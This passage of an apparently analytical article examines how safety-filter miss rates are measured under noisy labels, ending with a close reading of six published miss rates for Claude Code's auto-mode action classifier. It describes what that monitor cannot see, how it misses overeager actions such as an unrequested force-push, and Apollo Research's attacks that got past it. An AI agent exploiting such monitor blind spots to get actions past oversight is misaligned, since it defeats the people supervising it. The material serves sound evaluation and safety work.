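| CourtGuard, one round of debate | 83.6% | 90.4% | 1,523 | 1,619 |
| CourtGuard, two rounds | 86.2% | 92.7% | 1,527 | 1,619 |
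| Three copies of Llama-70B, voting | 77.5% | 82.1% | 1,529 | 1,593 |
| WildGuard | 88.2% | 93.5% | 1,499 | 1,569 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 10.5% | 10.4% | 927 | 939 |

(The CourtGuard rows are for the versions that run on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which gained more recall than any other filter in the paper.)

The voting Llama models had two more correct verdicts than the best version of CourtGuard before the audit and 26 fewer after it. Suleymanov and colleagues attribute the wider gap between CourtGuard and conventional filters to the removal of label noise, but an audit confined to labels CourtGuard disputed would tend to widen the gap anyway.

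Many of the changes were probably right. WildGuard had no part in choosing the disputes, yet the changed labels gave it 70 more correct verdicts. The audit must have changed at least 96 labels to produce the one-round version's gain, and if it changed exactly 96, WildGuard's verdicts matched 83 of the new labels and only 13 of the old ones. This isn't proof, because AI filters could share a mistake that the original annotators did not make. But some of the published examples are clear corrections. For instance, one benchmark had labelled a description of foxglove unsafe, although the description warns readers that the plant can be toxic.

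Other label changes are debatable. In one case, a user asked how to find chop shops (garages that strip stolen cars), and the chatbot suggested contacting the police, the vehicle-licensing department and junkyards. The audit changed the label from safe to unsafe because the response gives "actionable guidance". Reviewers who had not first read an argument for the change might well have kept the original label.

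Suleymanov and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to differences between the benchmarks. Some benchmarks label the user's prompt and others the chatbot's response, and each has its own list of harms. ToxicChat, a 2023 collection of real conversations, contains several empty responses, which cannot be harmful if the policy concerns only what the chatbot wrote. The paper therefore says that changing a label does not necessarily mean the original was wrong.

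That explanation is sensible, but if the policy changed, all 1,785 items should have been relabelled under the new one. Instead, only items whose old labels differed from CourtGuard's verdicts could be relabelled, so the audited set mixes two standards. The benchmark and the one-round version of CourtGuard had both labelled the same 840 items harmless. If 65 of those (8%) are harmful under the new policy, the one-round version's recall returns to its original value.

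### Where existing datasets get their labels

A model can also influence labels before anyone reads an item. Suppose a developer runs a moderation classifier over a log, sends people only the items that score above a threshold, and treats the rest as harmless. If 40 of the filter's 400 catches and 60 of its 100 misses fall below the threshold, perfect human labelling of the items above it gives a recall of 90%, as in the table's third row. The dataset's developers could truthfully say that people had labelled every item marked harmful. Anyone who measures recall on ToxicChat or a similar dataset should find out how its developers chose the items for human labelling, as well as who labelled them.

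Models now help make safety datasets at several stages. According to Suleymanov and colleagues, people and GPT-4 together produced the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training. Shang and colleagues used LLM judges at every stage of building their agent benchmark and kept a new scenario only if the judges agreed that it changed just the intended feature. They audited the process by hand several times, but the surviving scenarios may still be easier than real ones for a filter built on a similar model. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents another filter, uses synthetic verdict labels. A human annotator independently scored 82 sampled reasoning traces to check the LLM that had accepted or rejected them.

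Synthetic labels can still be good enough for training a filter, where some errors are tolerable. Measuring a miss rate requires more accurate labels, because a few dozen harmful examples missed by both the labeling process and the filter can halve the measured rate.

### A procedure for independent labels

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, is a good model for the labelling itself. Two professionals from the internet industry each labelled 198 outputs from eight agents, including 40 borderline cases. They saw the instruction, the history, a screenshot, the safety rules and the agent's output, but not the agent's identity, the existing reference label, any automated scores or the other expert's answers. The researchers calculated agreement from the two independent sets of labels (the 95% interval for kappa ran from 0.69 to 0.85) before a third expert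 settled the uncertain cases.

A filter's developer could adapt this as follows:

1. Write the policy, including rulings on borderline examples, before anyone sees the filter's verdicts, and store a dated copy.
2. Choose labellers who had no part in developing the filter, and don't use a model from the same family.
3. Show them the item and whatever context the policy requires. Hide verdicts, scores, explanations, model names and earlier labels. In an agent's log, also cut the guard's "blocked" message and everything after it, because these reveal the verdict.
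4. Have two people label each item separately, calculate their agreement, and send their disagreements to a third.
5. Keep every original label beside the final one.
6. Freeze the set before anyone tunes the filter, its prompt or its threshold against it.

In step 4, the third person sees items because the two labellers disagreed on them, regardless of the filter's verdicts, so this adjudication is not discrepant resolution. Both labellers may still overlook the same harmful item, but if they can't see the filter's verdicts, those verdicts can't bias them towards overlooking the items it missed.

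Blinding labellers to a filter's verdicts doesn't remove any assumptions they share with the filter's designers. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, hid its automated judge's verdicts and explanations from two annotators, who each labelled 216 records. Both were internal to the project and specialised in agent safety, so they may have shared assumptions with whoever wrote the judge's instructions.

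LPS-Bench also shows why the original labels are worth keeping. It reports that the judge matched the human consensus on 202 records, or 96.19%. That percentage implies a total of 210, so the calculation apparently leaves out six of the 216 records, presumably because the annotators disagreed on them. Counting those six as mismatches would lower the figure to 93.5%. With both annotators' labels for every record, readers could calculate the rate either way.

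Freezing the set also prevents the labels from influencing the filter. A developer who keeps adjusting a prompt until it scores well on the test set teaches the filter the labellers' mistakes along with the policy. The filter's errors then correlate with the labellers' errors, and statistical corrections struggle to remove that correlation. If somebody later finds wrong labels, the developer should check the agreed items for errors too, publish a new version of the set, and score every filter again.

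Labellers who can't see the filter's explanation may overlook a danger that a good explanation would have pointed out. The developer can still use the explanations in a second round of labelling. For a random sample of all items, not just the disputed ones, each labeller first records a blind label, then reads the explanation and records another. The developer calculates recall from the blind labels and compares the two sets to see how often the explanations change labellers' minds.

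## Correcting for labels that are still wrong

Careful labellers who never see the filter's verdicts still make mistakes. When harm is rare, even a very low error rate can make a good filter's recall look very poor.

### How label errors hide a good filter

Suppose 100,000 items include 500 harmful ones, and a filter flags 90% of the harmful items and 2% of the harmless ones. The labels mark 95% of the harmful items as harmful and 99% of the harmless ones as harmless, and they err independently of the filter. The expected counts are:

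| Filter | Label | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Harmful | 427.5 | 19.9 | 447.4 |
| Flags | Harmless | 22.5 | 1,970.1 | 1,992.6 |
| Lets through | Harmful | 47.5 | 975.1 | 1,022.6 |
| Lets through | Harmless | 2.5 | 96,534.9 | 96,537.4 |

A filter whose true recall is 90% has a measured recall of 447.4 / 1,470, or 30%. Only 1% of harmless items are mislabeled as harmful, but that is 995 items, twice the number of harmful items in the whole set. These mislabeled items account for 975 of the filter's 1,023 apparent misses.

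*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives the general formula for medical tests, which amounts to a weighted average. Here, 475 of the items labelled harmful are in fact harmful, and the filter flags 90% of them. The other 995 are harmless, and it flags 2% of them. Harmful items that the labelling missed don't bias the measured recall here, because whether an item was missed is unrelated to the filter's verdict on it.

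Radiologists have the same problem when they use LLMs to extract labels from written reports. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 cases, of which 10% had the disease. A perfect diagnostic model had a measured sensitivity of only about 53% when the labels were right about every diseased case and 90% of the healthy ones. (The abstract pairs the 53% with a label specificity of 95%, but the results section and the arithmetic both give 90%.)

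So a developer whose filter scores 30% may have a good reason to improve the labels. Discrepant resolution would require reviewing 3,015 disputed items and bias recall upwards. Re-reading all 1,470 items labelled harmful, whether or not the filter flagged them, takes less work and is fairer. A perfect reader would throw out the 995 false labels and leave 475 harmful items, of which the filter flagged 427.5, or 90%.

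### Working backwards from known error rates

If re-reading is impossible but the labels' error rates are known, we can sometimes calculate the true recall. Let *a* be the share of harmful items that are labelled harmful, and *b* the share of harmless items that are labelled harmless (the labels' specificity). Suppose there are *N* items, of which *H* are truly harmful, and the filter flags *G* items, of which *T* are truly harmful.

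1. The labels mark *aH* + (1 − *b*)(*N* − *H*) items as harmful. Subtracting (1 − *b*)*N* leaves (*a* + *b* − 1)*H*.
2. Among the flagged items, the labels mark (1 − *a*)*T* + *b*(*G* − *T*) as harmless. Subtracting this from *bG* leaves (*a* + *b* − 1)*T*.
3. Dividing the second result by the first cancels the common factor and leaves *T* / *H*, which is recall.

Written as shares of all items,

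recall = [*b* × P(flagged) − P(flagged, labelled harmless)] / [P(labelled harmful) − (1 − *b*)].

In the example, this is (0.99 × 2.440% − 1.9926%) / (1.470% − 1%) = 0.423 / 0.470, or 90%, as it should be. Staquet and colleagues published an equivalent formula in 1981. The developer doesn't need to know *a* at all, but does need to know *b* extremely well:

| Specificity assumed for the labels | Corrected recall, 0.5% of items harmful | Corrected recall, 5% of items harmful |
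|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 114% | 82% |
| 99.0% (true value) | 90% | 80% |
| 99.1% | 75% | 78% |

The last column uses the running example of 10,000 items, where true recall is 80%. When harm is rarer, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers in the denominator, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point in *b* is enough to give an impossible answer. To estimate *b* that precisely, experts would have to check about 38,000 harmless items.

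*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested the formula in simulations. When errors were independent and 30% of patients were ill, the formula was accurate in reasonably large samples. When fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients were ill, it sometimes gave estimates below 0 or above 1. When 1% were ill, its average estimate of sensitivity was over five trillion.

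They also applied it to a real study of 261 patients, which compared a cell test for precancerous changes with a biopsy. The test was positive for 40 of the 62 patients with a positive biopsy, a sensitivity of 65%. An earlier study had estimated the biopsy's specificity at 91%, and correcting for this raised the estimated sensitivity of the test to 89%, with a 95% interval from 79% to 95%. But that interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the 91%. The corrected sensitivity would be 82% if the biopsy's specificity were 93%, and almost 100% if the specificity were 89%.

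### When the errors are correlated

The formula is also valid only if the filter and the labels err independently. If they don't, it can make the estimate less accurate. In the correlated version of the running example, 90% of the harmful items that the filter flags are labelled harmful, but only 40% of those it misses are. True recall is 80% and measured recall is 73%. The formula gives 90%, so the correction turns a seven-point underestimate into a ten-point overestimate.

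Shared false alarms can distort corrected recall even more when harm is rare. In the set of 100,000 items, the filter flags 2% of the 995 harmless items that are labelled harmful. These items might well look alarming, like questions about household poisons, and such items also tend to set off the filter. If it flagged 5% of the 995, only 30 more items, and its overall false-alarm rate stayed at 2%, corrected recall would be 96%. If it flagged 10%, corrected recall would be 107%. The developer would know that 107% was wrong, but would see nothing suspicious about 96%.

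For overlooked harm, the developer can at least calculate how much a correlation between the labels' errors and the filter's would change recall. If harmless items are almost always labelled correctly, the true ratio of catches to misses is the corrected ratio multiplied by *r*, where *r* is the share of the filter's misses that are labelled harmful divided by the same share for its catches. A corrected recall of 90% means nine catches per miss. If misses are labelled harmful half as often as catches, there are really 4.5 catches per miss, and recall is 82%. If they are labelled harmful a third as often, recall is 75%. One way to estimate *r* is to plant known harmful items among those the labellers read, then compare the share they recognise among items the filter missed with the share among items it flagged.

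A developer who knows nothing about the correlation can still calculate limits on recall. In the running example, the labels' error rates imply that 400 of the 495 items labelled harmful really are harmful, along with 100 of the rest. The filter let through 173 of the 495 and caught the other 322. At worst, all 173 are harmful and the filter also missed the 100 harmful items among the rest, so it caught 227 of the 500 harmful items. At best, all 322 are harmful and it also caught those 100, so it caught 422. Recall is therefore between 45% and 84%. The same calculation for the set of 100,000 items gives 0% to 94%, a range too wide to tell the developer much.

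Scoring a filter against a second set of labels can expose some kinds of dependence between the filter and the first set. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) used labels from an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, to train an add-on that reverses a safety classifier's verdict when the verdict is probably wrong. The add-on improved agreement with the judge's labels in all six combinations of classifier and dataset, but improved agreement with human labels in only four. The judge agreed with people fairly well (kappa of 0.84 on one dataset and 0.77 on the other), but an add-on trained on its labels also learns some of its mistakes, and scoring against the same judge counts those mistakes as successes.

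### Correcting a rate is a different problem

People who evaluate LLMs have recently revived a related formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It corrects a rate, such as the prevalence of a disease or the share of attacks on a chatbot that succeed:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

In the example, the filter flags 2.44% of the 100,000 items. Its recall is 90% and its specificity 98%, so the true rate of harm is (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.5%. Because the formula takes the filter's recall as an input, a developer can't use it to find that recall. Any errors in the labels used to measure the inputs also carry through to the result. A developer who used the recall and specificity measured against the faulty labels would get a rate of 1.47%, which is the share of items labeled harmful.

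*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction when an LLM judge grades responses. People label a smaller calibration set, which is used to estimate the judge's error rates. The paper also gives a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of both this set and the set the judge grades. The interval can be wide relative to the estimate when harm is rare. With 1,000 harmless items in the calibration set, uncertainty about the judge's specificity alone would add about one percentage point either side of that 0.5%.

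Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare Rogan and Gladen's formula with prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's rate on the full set and subtracts the average difference between judge and human labels on a random subset. They prove that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates in large samples. Lee and colleagues reply, in effect, that this method depends on the subset being random. If the human labels come from a different mix of items, prediction-powered inference can be biased, while Rogan and Gladen's formula still works, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both mixes.

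That proviso makes it tempting to calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions with known answers, using two LLM judges to grade two models. In biology, Google's Gemma 3 was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The estimated lead, in points, was:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
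|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Prediction-powered, separate calibration | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw scores already favoured the wrong model. Shared calibration multiplied that model's apparent lead by 2.6 with Mistral Large as judge and by 1.9 with Gemma 4, and both intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's, so no single pair of error rates fitted both models. Prediction-powered inference favoured the right model but exaggerated its lead.

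Fiedler recommends calculating the formula's denominator, recall plus specificity minus 1, separately for each model. A value near zero, or a clear difference between models, is a warning. In biology with Mistral Large as judge, the values were 0.09 and 0.38. But passing this check isn't enough. In mathematics, the difference between the models' values was compatible with zero, and the two models were nearly tied. Shared calibration still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that again excluded zero.

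The same thing can happen with attack success rates. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on model A and 12% on model B. The judge wrongly flags 5% of each model's harmless responses, but it correctly flags 90% of A's harmful responses and only 60% of B's, perhaps because B writes them less explicitly. The measured success rates are then 13.5% for A and 11.6% for B, so B wrongly looks safer. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 10% and 7.8%, which slightly widens the gap. FAR.AI's argument that its evaluator's misses don't affect comparisons between models therefore holds only if the evaluator misses a similar share of each model's harmful responses.

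### Combining labellers by a fixed rule

Another approach is to build a better reference standard from several imperfect ones. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, proposed the composite reference standard as an alternative to discrepant resolution. Researchers choose a rule for combining other tests, such as "infected if either culture or PCR is positive", and leave the new test out of the rule.

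They applied three reference standards to the same 324 specimens from a study of a chlamydia test:

| Reference standard | Infected | Detected by the new test | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 23 | 20 | 87.0% |
| Discrepant resolution | 26 | 24 | 92.3% |
| Culture or PCR positive | 29 | 24 | 82.8% |

The composite gives a lower sensitivity than discrepant resolution for two reasons. First, PCR was negative for one of the culture-positive specimens that the new test had missed, and discrepant resolution removed that miss while the composite kept it. Second, PCR was positive for 2 of the 294 specimens that were negative on both culture and the new test. Discrepant resolution would not have retested any of those 294. If PCR had been positive for 9 of them, the composite's sensitivity would have been 67%.

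Chlamydia researchers could use an "either" rule because culture and PCR rarely give false positives. Safety labels often do, relative to the number of harmful items. Here is what happens in the set of 100,000 items with two labellers who each have the error rates above and err independently:

| Item counts as harmful if | Harmful items recognised | Harmless items called harmful | Measured recall |
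|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller says so | 475 | 995 | 30% |
| Either of two says so | 499 | 1,980 | 20% |
| Both say so | 451 | 10 | 88% |

The "both" rule also adds little work, because the second labeller needs to read only the 1,470 items that the first called harmful. But the rule depends on the second labeller making different mistakes. If the second repeats a tenth of the first's false alarms, measured recall drops to 74%. The rule also doesn't correct for harmful items that the first labeller overlooks.

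*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang et al., 2015) argues that everyone working on a disease should adopt the same composite reference. It found 20 typhoid studies that used a composite, but their ingredients and cut-offs varied, so the results weren't comparable. The argument applies well to safety filters too, but agreeing on a composite doesn't make it accurate. The paper gives an example with an invented population in which 20% of people have typhoid. Its composite requires a fever plus a positive result on either blood culture or a second test, and it correctly classifies 74% of people with typhoid and 88% of people without it. If all errors are independent, a new test with a true sensitivity of 80% would have a measured sensitivity of 52% against this composite. Measured against blood culture alone, which misses half of all infections but has no false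 positives in the example, its sensitivity would be 80%.

### Inferring the truth from patterns of agreement

A latent class model uses labels from several labellers without any rule for combining them. It treats each item's true status as hidden, and finds the prevalence and error rates that best fit how often each pattern of labels occurs. If two labellers usually agree and a third often differs from both, the model will tend to estimate a higher error rate for the third.

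Three labellers can produce eight patterns of yes and no. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The model assumes that the labellers err independently, and it has seven unknowns, the prevalence and two error rates for each labeller. It can therefore usually fit the data perfectly, but no information is left to test the assumption.

Alonzo and Pepe give an extreme example in which half of all patients are infected and three tests each detect 80% of infections, with no false positives. The tests all miss the same patients, so 40% of patients test positive on all three and 60% test negative on all three. Under a model that assumes independent errors, the estimates are that 40% of patients are infected and every test is perfect. Under a model that allows shared misses, the estimates can be that 50% are infected and each test has a sensitivity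 of 80%. Both models fit the data exactly, and so would one with 60% infected. For three LLM judges with the same blind spot, choosing between these answers would require information from outside the labels.

With four or more labellers, the data provide more numbers than the model needs, so the statistician can use the extra ones to test independence. If the test fails, the statistician has to choose among many ways to model the dependence. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, cites studies in which models with different dependence structures all fitted well but estimated different sensitivities and specificities. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the recall figure is right.

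Alonzo and Pepe also object that the model includes no definition of infection. The hidden class is whatever best explains the agreement between tests, which for LLM judges might be alarming vocabulary instead of harm. A composite rule can be a poor definition of harm, but readers can see the definition. However, the 2021 comparison of correction formulas suggests latent class models for cases where harm is rare or errors are correlated, because the simpler formula fails there. Latent class models are worth running to see how much the answer changes when the dependence assumption changes.

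### Llama Guard against a DeepSeek judge

A small comparison from August 2026 shows how little two imperfect labellers can establish. Shen, Fu and colleagues (*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, 2026) trained a model to resist attacks and used Llama Guard to count how many attacks still succeeded. To check that count, they had a DeepSeek-based judge re-examine 400 responses. Both labelled 36 responses unsafe and 325 safe. Only Llama Guard labelled another 26 unsafe, and only the DeepSeek judge labelled the remaining 13 unsafe.

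The two agree on 90% of responses, which sounds reassuring, but most of that is agreement on safe ones. Shen and colleagues report that the DeepSeek judge has a false-negative rate of 42%, treating Llama Guard as the reference. Swap the roles and Llama Guard misses 13 of the 49 responses that the DeepSeek judge calls unsafe, or 27%. Neither figure is a miss rate in the strict sense. The real ones depend on which responses were harmful:

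| If the truly harmful responses are | Llama Guard misses | DeepSeek judge misses |
|---|---|---|
| Those both call unsafe | 0 of 36 (0%) | 0 of 36 (0%) |
| Those Llama Guard calls unsafe | 0 of 62 (0%) | 26 of 62 (42%) |
| Those the DeepSeek judge calls unsafe | 13 of 49 (27%) | 0 of 49 (0%) |
| Those either calls unsafe | 13 of 75 (17%) | 26 of 75 (35%) |
| Those either calls unsafe, plus 16 of the 325 | 29 of 91 (32%) | 42 of 91 (46%) |

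A latent class model can't distinguish between these rows, because it has five unknowns and two labellers supply only three independent numbers. The correction formula needs Llama Guard's specificity on these responses, which nobody has measured. Sandoval and Topcu found that the Llama-Guard-3 version flagged 4.9% of safe items in one dataset and 4.1% in another. Using those rates cuts the DeepSeek judge's apparent miss rate from 42% to between 21% and 25%. But Sandoval and Topcu measured those rates on other data and against a different LLM judge.

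The two judges may also be applying different standards. Shen and colleagues read some of the disputed responses from the untrained model and found that the DeepSeek judge seemed to require more before calling a response unsafe. In that case, much of the disagreement is about policy, and no statistical method can determine which policy is right. With only 400 responses, the best solution is for people to label all of them under a written policy.

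### Choosing a method and reporting a range

For larger sets, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Estimate how many harmless items the labels call harmful. If they make up a large part of all the items labelled harmful, don't rely on the unrevised recall.
2. If experts can read more items, have them re-read everything labelled harmful and random samples of the rest, without seeing the filter's verdicts. Weight the results by the chance of selection. The original labels then serve only to plan the sample, so their errors can't bias the estimate.
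3. If experts can't read more, use the correction formula only when the labels' specificity comes from a random check of similar items and there is a good reason to expect independent errors. Calculate recall at both ends of the confidence interval for specificity. Treat a result above 100% or below 0% as a sign that the method has failed, and don't round it to the nearest possible value.
4. If there are several labellers, fix the rule for combining them before running the filter. When harm is rare, prefer a rule that requires agreement. Use latent class models only as a check, with at least two dependence structures, and report every result.
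5. Recalculate recall on the assumption that the labels recognise the filter's misses half as often as its catches, unless there is evidence for a better figure.
6. Report the lowest and highest recall that these calculations give, and state the assumption behind each.

Suppose the developer in the 100,000-item example takes the second step. Experts re-read the 1,470 items labelled harmful and the 1,993 that were flagged but labelled harmless, and find about 450 catches and 48 misses. They also read a random 2,000 of the 96,537 items that were neither flagged nor labelled harmful, and find nothing harmful. At 95% confidence, those 96,537 items could still include up to about 145 misses. If the experts' labels are right, recall is between 70% and 90%, and the developer should report a miss rate of 10% to 30%.

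## Reading six miss rates for one agent guard

The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode is a good case for applying these methods because it has at least six published miss rates. These six date from 2026 and range from 5.7% to 81%.

### What the classifier sees and what skips it

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then approves read-only actions and most edits in the working folder. It sends almost everything else, including most shell commands, to the classifier.

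The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's actions (apart from simple lookups) and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to wrongly approve an action, or the output of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, it can't always determine where the agent got the name of its target, a limitation Anthropic accepts.

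A miss rate from March describes an earlier version of the guard. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic has also added blocking rules, some tied to particular versions of Claude Code, and now tells the classifier whether a repository is public and whether a destructive command would discard uncommitted work.

### The six figures

Anthropic published the first two figures on 25 March 2026 and two more in August. One of the August figures comes from a two-week exercise in which an AI safety company tried to get attacks past the guard. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the exercise from the attackers' side. The remaining two of the six figures come from the outside studies that used AmPermBench's vaguely worded requests.

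| Miss rate | Published | Version | Sample | What decides that an action is dangerous | Part tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | March, Anthropic | Classifier on Sonnet 4.6 | 52 real actions from employees' sessions | An employee denied the action, or someone flagged it later | Classifier, both stages |
| 5.7% | March, Anthropic | Classifier on Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Anthropic generated them as leaks | Classifier, both stages |
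| 81% | April, Ji and colleagues | Release from before 4 April | 142 unsafe actions | Benchmark's reference answer, applied by an LLM judge | Whole permission system, including edits that skip the classifier |
| 11% | August, Anthropic | Not stated | Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | The study planted them | Auto mode's decision on each command |
| 7% | August, Anthropic | After hardening, number not stated | Synthetic attacks, number not stated | Apollo Research designed them as attacks | Classifier |
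| 54% | November, Yang and colleagues | 2.1.311, classifier on Sonnet 5 | 24 out-of-scope actions | Benchmark's reference answer, applied by a fixed rule | Classifier only |

Chance can't explain this spread. Ji and colleagues give a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4% for their 81%, while the interval for the 5.7% is about 4% to 7%. Anthropic's 17%, 11% and 7% come from three unrelated sets of actions, so they aren't evidence that the guard improved steadily from March to August, though it may well have improved.

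### The 52 real actions

The 17% miss rate deserves the closest look because it is the only one of the six based on dangerous actions that agents took during ordinary work. Anthropic calls it "the honest number". It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

That interval accounts only for random sampling error, and these actions weren't a random sample. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee denied the action or where it was flagged afterwards. A dangerous action that the employee approved and nobody noticed later can't be in the set. If the actions that people overlook are also harder for the classifier to catch, as seems likely, the true miss rate is above 17%.

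The set could also be biased in the opposite direction and contain too many misses. If some of the employees were already running an early version of auto mode, the actions flagged afterwards would include the ones it had let through. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 52 came from denials and how many from later flags.

Anthropic also used the set to develop the classifier. It tuned the quick first stage to catch more of these actions than the second stage does. It also used the set to compare different inputs, and found that the classifier did worse when it could read the agent's explanations and the output of commands. Choices made this way tend to work better on the set used to make them than on new actions. If they turned just three misses into catches that wouldn't carry over, the miss rate on new actions would be about 23%.

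Anthropic's published miss rate of 6.6% for the first stage doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, since 3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. Perhaps Anthropic averaged several runs or used a slightly different set for that stage. The "9 misses" behind the 17% is a reconstruction, and the actual count may have varied from run to run.

Taken at face value, the two rates show where the misses occur:

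| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Employees' ordinary actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also clears about 5 of the 52 dangerous actions, more than the first stage lets through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

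The classifier's miss rate was three times as high for real overeager actions as for synthetic leaks, probably because real overeager actions nearly always start from something the user asked for. Someone who generates a synthetic attempt to send a password to a stranger's server has no reason to include a user who partly asked for it.

### The 10,000 harmless actions

The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' sessions. Auto mode would have blocked about 40 of them. Anthropic doesn't say how it verified that the actions were harmless. It may have assumed so because dangerous actions are rare.

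The assumption barely affects the false-alarm rate. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous and the classifier blocked 8 of them. Then 32 of the 40 blocks would be false alarms, and the rate would be 0.3% instead of 0.4%. But the other two dangerous actions would be misses from real traffic, which the set of 52 has too few of, and the calculation would count them as correct approvals. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 10,000 include reads and edits that would never reach the classifier. If they do, the false-alarm rate among actions the classifier judges is higher.

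Other texts that repeat the figures mostly omit these qualifications. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the guard catches "roughly 83% of overeager behaviors" but doesn't give the sample size. Ji and colleagues describe the 17% as measured on "production traffic", although only the false-alarm rate came from an ordinary run of actions. They do say that their 81% reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's number.

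### Commands planted before 1,053 testers

For its August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it was measuring. They denied 143 of the 1,053 commands, while auto mode blocked 937 of them.

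Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and allowed 6 that a tester denied. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The miss rate is 116 out of 1,053, or 11%. The study planted the commands, so all of them count as dangerous whatever the testers or the classifier decided. This makes the 110 commands that both missed visible, which they would not be in ordinary data. Suppose nobody had known which commands were dangerous, and Anthropic had used the testers' decisions as first-pass labels and sent the 806 disagreements to a perfect reviewer. The reviewer would have found every disputed command dangerous, but the 110 shared misses would have gone uncounted, so auto mode would have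 appeared to miss 6 out of 943, or 0.6%. Discrepant resolution would have understated auto mode's miss rate by a factor of 17.

The same table is relevant to the set of 52. Auto mode missed 4% of the commands that testers denied and 12% of those they approved. An evaluator who collected only the denied commands, as Anthropic partly did in March, would have put the miss rate at 4% instead of 11%. This adjustment can't be applied directly to the set of 52, since employees working on their own code may notice different things from paid testers. Still, the table is direct evidence that this guard can miss the same dangers people do.

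The precision of the 11% depends on how many different commands the study used, which Anthropic doesn't say. With 1,053 unrelated commands, the interval would be about 9% to 13%. But the miss rate would also be 11% if the study used only nine commands, each shown equally often, and auto mode allowed one of them every time and blocked the other eight. In that case, a different choice of nine could have given 0% or 33%.

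The commands were also "clearly dangerous" by design, so the study mostly leaves out the disputes over consent that caused the misses in March. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the harmless commands in the same sessions, though a guard that blocked more commands of every kind would have scored better.

The result is strong evidence that auto mode catches more dangerous commands than the testers did, because both judged the same commands and the gap was very large. Testers denied about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate didn't change. Developers might be more careful with their own projects than with a test environment, but Anthropic's usage data suggest that they aren't very careful there either, since users approve 97% of permission prompts. Willison accepted that auto mode beats constant human approval,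 but pointed to the 11% that still gets through and asked for more independent confirmation.

### Apollo Research's attacks

Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It then gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic hardened the classifier against them, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo Research tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

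The before-and-after comparison is sound because the attacks stayed the same. Some of the changes must be noise, since Yang and colleagues found that the guard's verdicts vary between runs, but noise should produce about as many new misses as new catches. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks started at 12%, then for every 100 attacks the classifier gained about six catches and lost fewer than two. That gives a miss rate of about 8% on attacks that Anthropic couldn't prepare for, which is a better figure to quote than the 7%, because the 7% includes the attacks that Anthropic had studied.

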